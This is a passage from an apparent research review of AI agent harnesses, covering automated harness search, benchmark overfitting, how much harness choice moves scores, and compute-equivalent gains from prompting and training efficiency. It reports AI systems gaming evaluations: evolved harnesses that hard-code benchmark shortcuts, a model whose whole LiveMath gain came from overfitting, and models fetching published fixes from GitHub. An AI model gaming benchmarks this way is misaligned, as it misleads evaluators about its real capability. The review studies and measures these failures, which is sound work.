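Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, developed a way to divide a gain into its sources. Let H₀ be the original harness, H₁ the evolved one, and S the score on the search tasks. They build two more harnesses for comparison. H₀⁺ is the original with as much inference compute as the evolved one uses, for example by voting over several runs. H₁⁻ is the evolved harness without any shortcuts that work only on this benchmark. Then

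S(H₁) − S(H₀) = [S(H₁) − S(H₁⁻)] + [S(H₀⁺) − S(H₀)] + [S(H₁⁻) − S(H₀⁺)].

The brackets measure overfitting, extra compute and everything else, in that order. Ding and colleagues applied this to 25 combinations of model, benchmark and search system, including Meta-Harness, SkillOpt and Agentic Harness Engineering. In the 21 cases with a statistically significant gain, overfitting accounted for an average of 54% of the gain and extra compute for 14%. General improvement accounts for at most the remaining third, and its share may be smaller because the AI agent that looked for the shortcuts and the person who checked its work could have missed some.

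In one of the extreme shortcuts, Meta-Harness turned a 66-line harness for a tiny Qwen model playing the household text game ALFWorld into a 503-line program that listed where objects usually are and how to complete each type of task. The program solved every search task without calling the Qwen model, so the stronger model that wrote the program had solved the benchmark in its place.

On LiveMath, a multiple-choice test of research mathematics, all three systems found the same flaw in the questions. In 21 of the 35 questions used for the search, one option was that another answer is correct but a stronger result can be proved, and this option was always right. The test questions had the same flaw, and one evolved harness correctly answered all 53 that included this option but only 31% of the other 71. Testing on new questions from the same benchmark therefore did not expose the problem.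 LiveMath was also one of the two benchmarks on which Shen and colleagues beat SkillOpt with a single edit, so the flaw may have contributed to that result.

Shortcuts were less common in software repair. On SWE-bench Verified, most of the significant gains involved no detectable overfitting or extra compute. But two harnesses whose gains passed both checks completely did worse than the originals on held-out tasks. Choosing the harness with a separate validation set, as many researchers recommend, improved held-out scores in 10 of 16 cases and lowered them in 6.

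Most of the models in this study were small, which gives a strong model more reason to write rules that replace them. But the problem also occurred when Claude Opus 4.8 tried to improve its own harness. Its entire 48.6-point gain on LiveMath came from overfitting, and it gained nothing on SWE-bench Verified.

### Moving a harness to new tasks and models

A harness can do harm as well as good on tasks the original already solves. Suppose the original solves a share p of the tasks. If a new harness rescues a share r of the failures and breaks a share q of the successes, the score changes by

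(1 − p) × r − p × q.

When p is 20%, a harness that fixes half of the failures raises the score even if it breaks every earlier success. The same harness lowers the score when p is 73.2% if it breaks more than about 18% of the earlier successes. Search can therefore improve a weak starting system much more easily than a strong one.

In *TransHarness*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) use this formula to explain why evolved harnesses often disappoint on new benchmarks. They ran several search methods on 100 tasks from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro and tested the resulting harnesses on DeepSWE, which has 113 tasks from other projects. The fixed model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, solved 73.2% of the DeepSWE tasks with its original harness. The middle columns of the table give shares of all runs.

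| Search method | Rescued (%) | Broken (%) | Net change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Harness | 12.7 | 16.8 | −4.1 |
| Self-Harness | 13.3 | 13.0 | +0.3 |
| TransHarness | 13.0 | 9.7 | +3.2 |

Meta-Harness had gained 2.0 points on the tasks used for the search. TransHarness fixed about as many failing runs as the other methods but broke fewer successful ones. It compares a successful and a failed run at the same task, and turns the difference into advice that appears only in certain situations. One draft of the advice was to run the tests before finishing and fix any failures. Because some failures have nothing to do with the task, a reviewing model narrowed the advice to failures caused by the agent's own edits. The system also discards advice that would appear in nearly every run.

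The 3.2-point gain has a 95% interval from −2.4 to 8.8, so on its own it could be chance. However, Xia and colleagues tested twelve combinations of model, harness and benchmark, and TransHarness improved all of them, by 1.1 to 7.9 points. That consistency is more convincing than any single result, though the method's own developers ran these tests, including those of the competing methods. The method also needed a lot of experience. Harnesses built from 25 or 50 tasks instead of 100 scored lower than the original harness.

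Changing the model can also remove the benefit. *VERSE* (2026) tested ten harnesses evolved for one small model on two larger ones, and the average gain was close to zero. Fixes for errors that many models make, such as misplaced quotation marks in commands, still helped, but fixes for one model's habits did not. *HarnessCompass* (2026) reports a better result. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 73.8% with a harness evolved with GPT-5.4, up from 70.0% with a harness that had only a command-line tool. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) tries to make improvements more general by drawing every batch of search tasks from five benchmarks, so each edit has to work for very different kinds of task.

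### How good models are at the search itself

Ursekar and colleagues, who work at the data company Scale AI, built HarnessOpt-Bench to compare models as harness designers. Each model receives a simple harness and a fixed budget for testing changes on practice tasks, then submits one final version. A separate server scores it on hidden test tasks. The benchmark measures the share of the possible improvement that the model achieved,

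g = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score).

Five models completed 111 scored runs. The table shows some of the average gains converted back into scores. OfficeQA tests question answering over a collection of documents, and BrowseComp-Plus tests research within a fixed set of web pages.

| Hidden test tasks | Original harness (%) | After GPT-5.6 Terra's changes (%) | After Claude Opus 5's changes (%) |
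|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeQA | 34 | 43 | 76 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 46 | 47 | 72 |
| Terminal-Bench | 24 | 27 | 46 |

These are large gains on tasks that the search never used, but the original harnesses were deliberately basic. They did about as well as the weakest publicly available harnesses, or worse. Xia and colleagues report that one evolved harness still trailed OpenCode, an established coding harness, with the same model on the same tasks. Much of the improvement may therefore come from rebuilding features that good harnesses already have.

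The ability has grown quickly in at least one family of models. Over five GPT releases, g on OfficeQA rose at every step, from 0.03 to 0.49. Models tended to gain more when they explored more parts of the harness, such as its tools, memory and time limits, and less when they spent more of their effort reading test results. The latter finding seems to conflict with Meta-Harness, where traces were important. The two are compatible if a short result for each task is often enough to locate a fault, because the models in HarnessOpt-Bench always had those results and rarely asked for full traces.

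So far, automated search has worked best when the starting harness was poor, or when an agent could keep adapting to one long task with detailed feedback. With a good harness and a strong model, results on unfamiliar tasks have ranged from a slight loss to a gain of a few points, and on Terminal-Bench, sampling several answers did better than search at the same budget. Small gains may still be worthwhile because the search takes far less compute than training. The TransHarness search used 132.7 million tokens, not counting the 300 runs it learned from. On a model the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, that would take about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations, or about 1/750,000 of the compute used for pre-training.

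## How far the harness moves a model's score

Researchers who kept the model fixed and swapped the harness have reported score changes ranging from no detectable difference to 28 points or more. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the kinds of harness they compared, the tasks they used and the limits they set.

### Studies that found large differences

*How good is your harness?*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, separates the effects of the model and the harness on agents' Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores. Picking the best harness raised scores about as much as picking the best model. A post on the forum LessWrong, *terminal bench leaderboard rankings luck or skill*, lists how much individual models' scores on the same leaderboard varied with the harness. Claude Haiku 4.5's scores differed by 22 points between two harnesses, Claude Opus 4.5's by 15 points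 across four, and Gemini 3 Pro's by only 4 points across four. Both analyses use entries from teams that chose their own combinations of model and harness, so neither is a controlled experiment.

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran 9 models on 9 benchmarks, in 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000. On two of the benchmarks, they compared a harness built for those tasks with a general-purpose one. The specialised harness did better in 9 of 12 comparisons on reproducing research papers and in 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. Some differences were large. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, cite the leaderboard's result that GPT-5 scored 46% on the SWE-bench tasks with SWE-agent and 12% with the general-purpose harness.

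*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) is the most careful of these experiments. GAIA tests general assistants on questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace published his hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data, then gave five models 139 questions, three times each, in three harnesses. The first was a plain ReAct loop. The second divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater that reviewed progress. The third had the model write a complete plan and then carry it out.

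The table shows the difference between each model's scores with its best and worst harnesses on the harder questions. A software fault stopped some runs of the Anthropic models, mostly in the two more structured harnesses. The first column counts those runs as failures, and the second leaves them out.

| Model | Faulty runs count as failures (points) | Faulty runs left out (points) |
|---|---|---|
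| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 | 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6 | 6 |

Opus had the largest difference once Starace left out the faulty runs, although he had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness. That 28-point figure may be too high. The fault occurred when the model fetched web pages, so leaving out those runs could have removed some of the hardest questions from the structured harnesses' scores. The tools also differed, since the structured harnesses had web search and a text editor while the ReAct loop had a web browser and no editor. All the models ran with their reasoning mode off, which probably made a harness that forces planning more valuable than usual.

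### Studies that found small differences

In February 2026 METR checked whether its simple harnesses were making models look weaker than they are. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. METR ran Opus 4.5 in its own ReAct loop and in Claude Code, and GPT-5 in its own Triframe harness and in Codex. Triframe has the model propose several actions at each step, rate them and carry out the best one.

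METR compared the results with a bootstrap, which estimates how much a result depends on which tasks happen to be in the test. A program draws tasks at random from the original set, allowing repeats, until it has a new set of the same size. It then recalculates both time horizons, records which harness is ahead, and repeats the process many times. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of these samples. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so Triframe was usually ahead. A difference is usually considered significant only if one side wins at least 97.5% of the samples, and neither result comes close. The 50.7% figure is no evidence that Claude Code, the more elaborate product, is better than ReAct, but it doesn't prove the two are equal, since a very imprecise test could also produce a figure near 50%.

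METR also checked whether Claude Code had needed more tokens, but raising its budget from 8 million to 32 million barely changed the preliminary result.

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) compared three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, Goose solved 48% and both OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK solved 50%. With MiniMax M2.5, Goose solved 38% and the other two each solved 46%. On failed tasks, Goose tended to stop when it was stuck, OpenHands-SDK more often submitted wrong solutions, and OpenCode more often ran out of time.

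OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, but much of that gap could come from the harnesses counting tokens differently, a possibility Vats and Golev mention. Goose's total with Qwen works out at roughly 750 tokens per turn, which is hardly enough for a harness's instructions, let alone a growing history. OpenCode's works out at about 26,000.

### Swapping the harness and running it again

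Because models choose tokens at random, a second run in the same harness also gives a different score. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) compared the effect of a rerun with the effects of swapping the harness and swapping the model. They tested seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a rerun typically flipped 13% of tasks between pass and fail. Swapping the harness also flipped 13%, while swapping the model flipped 26%.

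If two runs disagree on a share d of n tasks, and chance alone decides which run wins each of those, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about

√(d / n).

If two harnesses get different results on 13% of 45 tasks, the standard error of the difference between their scores is 5.4 points. About one comparison in twenty will therefore show a gap of more than 10 points even when there is no real difference. Liu and Han calculate that they would miss a real difference of 13 points about half the time on these 45 tasks, but could usually detect one of 5 points on the benchmark's other 445 usable tasks. On those 445 tasks, Claude Code led mini-SWE-agent by an average of 0.2 points across four models, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to 1.2.

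Adding tasks makes a score more precise than repeating the same tasks does, because attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. According to the LessWrong post, treating all 52,104 attempts on the Terminal-Bench leaderboard as independent makes the intervals half as wide as they should be. With the correct intervals, chance could explain 24 of the 25 gaps between neighbouring entries.

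The 8-point difference in Vats and Golev's study amounts to just four tasks, and its 95% interval runs from −18 to 0. Starace's results are harder to attribute to chance. With faulty runs counted as failures, Opus 4.7 scored 14 points higher with the planner, actor and rater than with ReAct, and the interval runs from 6 to 22. But the best-minus-worst figures in the table above can never be negative, so chance would usually put them a few points above zero even if all three harnesses were equally good.

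### Splitting a score between model and harness

Suppose researchers test every model in every harness, and let B(m, h) be the score of model m in harness h. Zhang and colleagues split the variance of these scores (their average squared distance from the overall mean) into three parts:

Var(B) = Var(average score of each model) + Var(average score of each harness) + interaction.

The interaction between model and harness covers cases where a harness helps some models and hurts others. If each pairing has only one score, the interaction also includes random variation. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* argues that the harness and interaction parts are often larger than the model part, but only for long tasks and models of similar strength.

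The condition about similar strength matters a great deal. Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026), in *ShellBench*, tested current models on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant that every guest can reach and afford. Averaged over harnesses, the models scored between 18.8% and 62.5%. Averaged over the eleven models that ran in all five harnesses, the harnesses scored between 42.9% and 45.2%. Koc and colleagues concluded that the harness matters little. (Several of them maintain OpenClaw, one of the harnesses, though it led by only a hundredth of a point.)

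Applying the formula to their published scores gives the shares below. The top four models are GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Carbon, and their averages are within 4 points of each other.

| Models included | Model (%) | Harness (%) | Interaction and chance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eleven | 96 | under 1 | 4 |
| Top four | 15 | 47 | 39 |

The same experiment can therefore support either side of the debate. Someone choosing between a weak model and a strong one should think about the model first, but among the leading models, finding the right harness may bring a larger gain, mostly by avoiding a bad match. The two OpenAI models and Gemini scored 6 to 10 points lower in Claude Code than their averages in the other four harnesses, while Fable scored slightly higher.

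The harness's importance relative to the model depends on which models a study compares. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that the choice of model mattered 5.2 times as much as the choice of harness across 54 benchmarks, but its eight models ranged from the tiny GPT-5 nano to Claude Opus 4.6. In *MedicalHarness* (2026), the model accounted for 58% of the variance, the harness for 12%, the interaction between them for another 12%, and differences between repeated runs for 18%. On its memory tasks, the harness accounted for 0.64 times as much variance as the model across all five models, but 1.45 times as much across the three main ones.

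### Weak and broken harnesses

A harness looks better when it is compared with a weak one. Ursekar and colleagues had models improve a basic Terminal-Bench harness that at first solved 24.1% of the tasks. Ready-made coding harnesses solved between 33.3% and 60.7% with the same model that the basic harness used.

Even a good harness can score poorly if researchers connect it to a benchmark badly. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a complete one. A fault of this kind is one possible reason GPT-5 dropped from 46% to 12% on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Kapoor and colleagues found that on three other benchmarks, agents met an obstacle such as a crashing browser or an unavailable file in roughly 40% of their failed tasks.

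Very small models can do very badly in ordinary harnesses. *Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026) presents a harness for models that run on a laptop, which rejects a model's claim to have finished if the required files don't exist. A small Gemma model scored 0.821 in this harness and at most 0.271 in three existing ones. In those three, 53 of the model's 54 runs stopped within two minutes, although it had at least ninety minutes. Larger models usually manage such basics on their own, so a gap this size is weak evidence of how much a harness would change their scores. Wang and Huang also designed both the harness and the test.

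### Time limits

Weak baselines can't explain all of the differences between harnesses, because the ready-made ones in Ursekar and colleagues' comparison still differed by 27 points. The time limit on every Terminal-Bench task also widens such gaps.

*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared Codex with Terminus-2, a simple harness that many researchers use as a baseline. Under the normal time limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex, and GPT-5.4 mini about 30 points higher. With up to 32 times as long, the gap closed for GPT-5.4 and shrank to 5 points for GPT-5.4 mini. More than half of the failed attempts under the normal limits had run out of time.

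Most of Codex's advantage therefore came from speed. Speed helps a user who is waiting for an answer, but it does not mean that the model could solve many more tasks in Codex. The leaderboard behind *How good is your harness?* enforces the benchmark's normal limits, so speed probably accounts for part of the large harness effect there too.

### Fit between model and harness

Even without a time limit, a harness can perform unusually badly or well with a particular model. In Liu and Han's study, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B. In 34 runs it cut off a long response without prompting the model to continue, and all but one of those runs failed. Claude Code also cut off responses but prompted the model to continue. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the 45 hardest tasks, but by less than 2 points on the larger set.

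A harness can change which model looks best. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four models on following a bank's rules of conduct. One Qwen model ranked first, at 93.6%, when the harness included a reviewer, and last, at 82.1%, when it had to find the rules through a search tool. The intervals of neighbouring models overlap, so the exact ranks are uncertain.

Training explains some of this fit. Liu and Han cite a finding that models fine-tuned on records from one harness lose up to 29 points in another, while models without that training vary far less. There is little evidence that every developer's own harness suits its models best. In ShellBench, for example, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.6% in Claude Code and 49.3% in both OpenClaw and Hermes.

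### Kinds of task and tuning to a benchmark

Harnesses matter more where the task depends on something they control. In *MedicalHarness*, the harness's share relative to the model's was larger on memory tasks than on tool-use tasks, which makes sense because the harness controls what the model can remember. On GAIA's easier questions, the gap between the best and worst harness was 13 points for Opus 4.7, 6 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 4 for GPT-5.5, smaller than on the harder questions. Commercial harnesses may not suit METR's tasks because developers build them for people who check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering to do more, although there was no user to reply.

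Some harnesses also do well because their makers tuned them to the benchmark. Lee and colleagues note that several teams optimise directly for Terminal-Bench 2. In a worse case, Kapoor and colleagues found that the official harness for a customer-service benchmark included actual test examples in its prompt. They dropped that harness from their analysis.

Private tasks avoid this problem. *Harness or Model?* (2026) used 80 of them to compare developers' own harnesses with a neutral one. Opus 4.8 solved 56.3% of the tasks at least once in two attempts with either harness. By the same measure, GPT-5.5 solved 62.5% with its developer's harness and 58.8% with the neutral one. Neither model showed a detectable difference, but the intervals are wide enough to allow a difference of several points in either direction. For Opus, the better harness also depended on the type of work.

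The controlled studies suggest that a strong, recent model's scores in two mature harnesses will usually differ by only a few points if both harnesses work properly and have enough time. A poor match between model and harness can lower the score by 10 points or more. Gaps of 20 points or more mostly involve a bare or faulty harness, a strict time limit or a very weak model. Starace's result for Opus is the main exception, but the differences in tools and the missing reasoning mode make it hard to tell how far it applies to normal use.

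### Published scores as lower bounds

A published score describes a model in one harness, and another harness might do better. If A(m) is what model m could achieve in the best possible harness, then for any particular harness h

A(m) ≥ B(m, h).

METR treats its own time horizons as reasonable lower bounds for this reason. According to Starace, METR spent two to three weeks of engineering time tuning harnesses for two of the models it tested and less on the others. Lower bounds for two models don't show which is more capable. In Starace's study, with faulty runs left out, Opus 4.7 scored 56% on the harder questions in the ReAct loop and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. GPT-5.5 scored 82% in its best harness, so it would look far ahead of Opus if compared with the first score and slightly behind if compared with the second.

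Faults in a benchmark can also lower scores. Buchanan and colleagues found problems in 28 of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks, including tests that rejected valid solutions. Fixing these problems raised some agents' scores by up to 12 points.

The inequality holds for a model's true success rate, but a published score can overstate that rate. In early runs with web access, Liu and Han found that the model had fetched the published fix from GitHub in 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen attempts, so they discarded those runs and cut off the internet. Choosing the best of many results can also inflate a score, because the best result is often partly luck. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which ten runs of one unchanged setup differed by up to 6 points. An evaluator who tries ten harnesses and reports the highest score could therefore report a gain that is only chance. To check, the evaluator needs to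 run the best harness again on new tasks.

The improvement from a better harness varies too much by model and task for anyone to correct a published score with a standard allowance. Rerunning the first harness and trying a second mature one is an easy way to check whether a particular score is fragile. If the two harnesses agree, as they did for METR, the score is probably close to what the model can achieve with existing general-purpose harnesses. A new kind of harness could still raise it, as happened when agents wrote their own tools while playing the ARC-AGI-3 games.

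## How much training compute the gains were worth

Percentage points are a poor unit for comparing these gains. Adding reasoning to the exemplars raised the largest PaLM's score on GSM8K by 39 points, and letting Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite its harness raised its score on the ARC-AGI-3 games by 34, but a point on one test may be much harder to gain than a point on the other. Points also don't show whether a developer could have got the same improvement by training a bigger model. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson and colleagues tried to solve both problems by estimating how much extra training compute would have produced each gain.

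### The compute-equivalent gain

The conversion has four steps:

1. Measure the score of a model trained with compute C, without the method.
2. Measure the score of the same model with the method.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute that a plain model would need to reach the second score.
4. Divide C′ by C. The result is the compute-equivalent gain.

A gain of 5 means the method helped as much as five times the training compute would have. This assumes that developers divide compute optimally between parameters and data, and that the extra compute goes into more general pre-training, not into training on the task itself.

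Davidson and colleagues used published results rather than running experiments. They looked for cases where a smaller model with a method beat a larger model without it. The larger model's training compute divided by the smaller model's is a lower bound on the gain from the method.

Their estimate for chain-of-thought prompting shows how this works. On GSM8K, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM scored 29.9% with reasoning in its exemplars, while the 540-billion-parameter PaLM scored 17.9% with ordinary exemplars. Google trained both on 780 billion tokens, so the rule of thumb for training compute gives

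(6 × 540 billion × 780 billion) / (6 × 62 billion × 780 billion) = 540 / 62 ≈ 9.

The smaller model scored 12 points higher, so the true gain on this benchmark must be more than ninefold, but it is hard to tell how much more. A straight line through the two plain scores, 9.6% and 17.9%, rises by 8.3 points for each ninefold increase in compute. On that line, a plain model would need about 200 times the compute of the 62-billion-parameter model to reach 29.9%. To match the 56.9% that the largest PaLM scored with reasoning, it would need about 26,000 times the compute of the largest PaLM. Neither figure is very reliable, since two points cannot establish a trend. Davidson and colleagues had the same problem with Minerva, a version of PaLM that Google fine-tuned on scientific text. A fitted line gave fine-tuning and voting together a 1.2-million-fold gain on the MATH benchmark. They thought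 some of these estimates were implausibly high.

### Estimates with and without extra training

The finding that most methods beat a fivefold increase in training compute rests largely on methods that use fine-tuning. Davidson and colleagues estimated the gain from 14 methods or combinations, and only three of those involve no training. The table lists these three first, followed by some of the others.

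| Method | Extra training | What the test measured | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot examples | none | language understanding (SuperGLUE) | above 26 |
| Chain-of-thought prompt | none | several skills, including word problems | above 9 |
| LATS agent | none | short programs (HumanEval) | above 10 |
| Toolformer | fine-tuning | facts, arithmetic and dates | above 20 |
| WebGPT | fine-tuning | long answers to questions | above 13 |
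| Fitted retrieval | fine-tuning | predicting Wikipedia text | above 43 |
| Trained verifier | fine-tuning | word problems (GSM8K) | above 26 |
| Minerva | fine-tuning | harder mathematics | above 67 |
| InstructGPT | fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | following instructions | above 3,900 |

The few-shot figure comes from GPT-3. The 6.7-billion-parameter version with examples in its prompt beat the 175-billion-parameter version without them, and OpenAI had trained both on 300 billion tokens. On two other benchmarks, one about everyday physics and one about answering questions in conversation, the smaller model with examples beat only the 13-billion-parameter version without them, so the examples were worth about a twofold increase in training compute.

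The LATS figure is less certain because OpenAI has not published the training compute of the models involved. On HumanEval, GPT-3.5 with the LATS search program did slightly better than GPT-4 without it. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations and GPT-3.5's at about a tenth of that, so LATS was worth about 10 times the training compute. On HotPotQA, LATS led the simpler ReAct loop by 39 points, while GPT-4 led GPT-3.5 by only 15, so Davidson and colleagues had to extrapolate and calculated a gain of 10^(39/15), or about 400. That extrapolation is based on only two models, and LATS had the further advantage of being told whether its answers were right.

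Sampling more answers can also replace a lot of training compute. AlphaCode, a family of models for competitive programming, generates many programs per problem, discards those that fail the example tests, and submits up to ten. A version with 300 million parameters that drew a million samples per problem did better than a version with 9 billion that drew a thousand, though the larger one took about 100 times as much compute to train. Drawing more samples requires no training, but AlphaCode also used a fine-tuned model to help choose among them.

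All these figures describe models from 2020 to 2023. Current reasoning models barely improve when told to think step by step, so the same calculation would now give that instruction a gain close to 1. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) suggests that developers have likewise trained coding agents to do much of the searching and error recovery that harnesses once handled.

### Weaknesses of the measure

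These lower bounds can still be too high. The largest PaLM was trained on too little text for its size, so it was weaker and easier for a smaller model to beat than a well-trained model with the same compute would have been. Davidson and colleagues therefore made a second estimate for chain-of-thought prompting with Anthropic models of 52 and 175 billion parameters, which were probably closer to the best balance of size and training text. On seven sets of questions, the gain was between 1.2 and 2. These questions were also less mathematical, which alone would lower the gain.

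On an eighth set, the AQuA mathematics problems, the larger plain model scored worse than the smaller one, so the fitted line sloped the wrong way. This produced a gain of 0.05, which would normally mean that the prompt did as much harm as removing 95% of the training compute. The prompt actually raised the larger model's score by more than 10 points.

The measure compares a method with extra pre-training, so it is high either when the method works well or when extra pre-training helps little. If no amount of pre-training would let a plain model do the task, C′ does not exist. This is true of many tools, such as a browser that finds recent news. Davidson and colleagues therefore gave no estimate for most agent programs, so the measure is least useful for the harnesses that add the most capability.

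Large gains can also be very narrow. Extra pre-training tends to improve a model at nearly everything, while a calculator improves it at arithmetic. Toolformer did not translate noticeably better even though one of its tools was a translation system. InstructGPT's gain of 3,900 comes from people's ratings of how well it followed instructions, which OpenAI had trained it to improve, and it gained nothing on many standard language benchmarks. Researchers also prefer to publish on benchmarks where their method does well, and are more likely to include a comparison with larger models when it makes their method look good.

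The amount of training compute a method is worth also depends on the size of the model. Adding reasoning to the exemplars lowered the 8-billion-parameter PaLM's score on GSM8K, so it was worth a factor of less than 1 in compute, but it was worth a factor of more than 9 for the 62-billion-parameter model. When the gain changes with size, the factor by which a plain model's compute must grow to match a model with the method can differ from the factor by which the method reduces the compute needed to match a plain model. Interpolating between the two smaller PaLM models suggests that a model of roughly 24 billion parameters that reasons step by step would match the plain 540-billion-parameter model. The method would then reduce the compute needed by a factor of about 22, whereas the straight line gave a factor of 26,000 for the increase in compute that the plain 540-billion-parameter model would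 need to match the same model with the method.

The gains also can't simply be multiplied. Multiplying the three figures for methods without training gives 26 × 9 × 10, or 2,340, but this counts part of the gain twice because LATS already has the model write out its reasoning. Different methods can also fix the same mistakes. On GSM8K, for example, using a Python interpreter and voting both corrected arithmetic slips. Davidson and colleagues suspected that returns generally diminish as methods are combined, but found too few studies that tested methods both separately and together to confirm this.

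SaferAI, which assesses the risks of AI models, wanted to know how much more capable a leaked or openly released model would become as people found better ways to use it. For that project, Eli and Joel extended the compute-equivalent gains into a trend over time. They called the resulting rates very rough and concluded that forecasts needed new experiments, especially on how well the methods combine and on tasks that are themselves dangerous.

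### Beside the growth of training compute

Since 2020 the training compute of the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year, with a 90% interval of four to six, according to Epoch AI. The total increase is about 10,000-fold. At that pace, a compute-equivalent gain of g is worth

ln g / ln 5 years

of growth in compute. A gain of 9 is worth about 16 months, and a gain of 26 about two years. For a change to a prompt that takes an afternoon to test, that is a remarkable return, even if the real figure is several times lower.

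A prompting method gives its gain once, while training compute has grown fivefold every year. To keep up, researchers would have to find new methods every year that together were worth a fivefold increase in compute, on most tasks and on top of existing methods. There is little sign of this, since a strong model in a mature harness has usually gained only a few points from a different harness or an automated search. Comparing the gains to training compute also leaves out the compute that each use takes.

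### Learning to train more efficiently

Developers also get more from each unit of training compute over time. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, measured this for pre-training with results from 231 models published between 2012 and 2023. They started from a scaling law,

L = E + A / Nᵅ + B / Dᵝ,

where L is the model's average error in predicting the next token, N its number of parameters and D its number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, and the other letters are constants. They then treated a model from a later year as if it had more parameters and more data than it really had, and estimated how fast this bonus grew.

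Ho and colleagues' main estimate was that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months (95% interval: 4.5 to 14.3 months), nearly a threefold improvement each year. At that rate, the compute needed would have fallen by a factor of about 22,000 from 2014 to 2023, while the compute developers used grew about a millionfold. They attributed 60% to 95% of the improvement in performance to larger models and datasets, and the rest to better training methods.

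They explicitly left out chain-of-thought prompting, search and other improvements to finished models. The gain of 9 from chain-of-thought prompting would therefore come on top of their trend. On the benchmarks where that figure holds, it was worth about two years of progress in pre-training efficiency.

The calculation behind the threefold rate assumes that every developer's methods were equally good at any given date. The estimate is off if developers with better methods tended to use more or less compute than others. In a 2026 review for Epoch AI, Ho called this objection potentially devastating, because the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower.

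### Efficiency that appears only at scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the inventions behind the factor of 22,000. They took a small modern transformer and put back older components one at a time, such as an earlier way of marking each token's position. Most of the newer components saved less than half the compute. The separate savings multiplied to a factor of 21.7, which includes the switch to the transformer from the LSTM, an older network that reads text in sequence. But the team measured a factor of only 7.9 for all the changes together, so training methods also combine less well than multiplication would suggest.

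The missing progress seemed to depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes and compared the compute each needed to reach the same error. For an easy target the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much, and for a harder one 29 times as much. Extending the curves to the compute that developers typically used in 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² operations, they estimated the total gain from all causes since 2012 at 3,360:

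| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352 |
| Better balance between parameters and data | 3.7 |
| All the other changes they counted | 2.6 |

The first two gains both grow with compute, and together they make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. A developer training with only 10¹⁶ operations might have seen about a 20-fold gain over the same period.

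Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains how such a gain can look like a steady flow of inventions. If developers switch to transformers once and then only train larger ones, measured efficiency relative to LSTMs rises every year even though nobody has invented anything new. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that transformers of a fixed design but growing size would appear to improve by about 63% a year compared with LSTMs. Compared with a slightly simpler transformer, they would keep a constant twofold advantage and show no improvement.

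The extrapolation is very long. Epoch AI points out that the LSTM experiments used fewer than 10¹⁷ operations, so small errors in the slope of a curve can change the result a great deal. An abstract by Gundlach and colleagues for ICML gives a total of 6,930, about twice the 3,360 in the revised paper.

Even if the result is right, it may not be a law of nature. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past progress favoured large scale, and illustrates an extreme case with

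C = min(A, T) × T.

Here C is capability (not compute, as above), A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the training compute. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until T increases too. The paper offers another explanation, that researchers developed methods suited to large scale because they expected compute to keep growing, and might have looked for different methods if the supply had been fixed.

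Gundlach and colleagues did not study prompting or harnesses, though they think the gains from harnesses might also depend on scale. The gains from chain-of-thought prompting depended on scale in 2022, so they came partly from the compute already used to train a large model.

### Catching up with earlier models

A much higher figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI. The analysis estimates how quickly other developers can match a score that someone has already reached, using an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each score on the index, it lists the models that reached that score with less training compute than any before them, then fits a line through these records.

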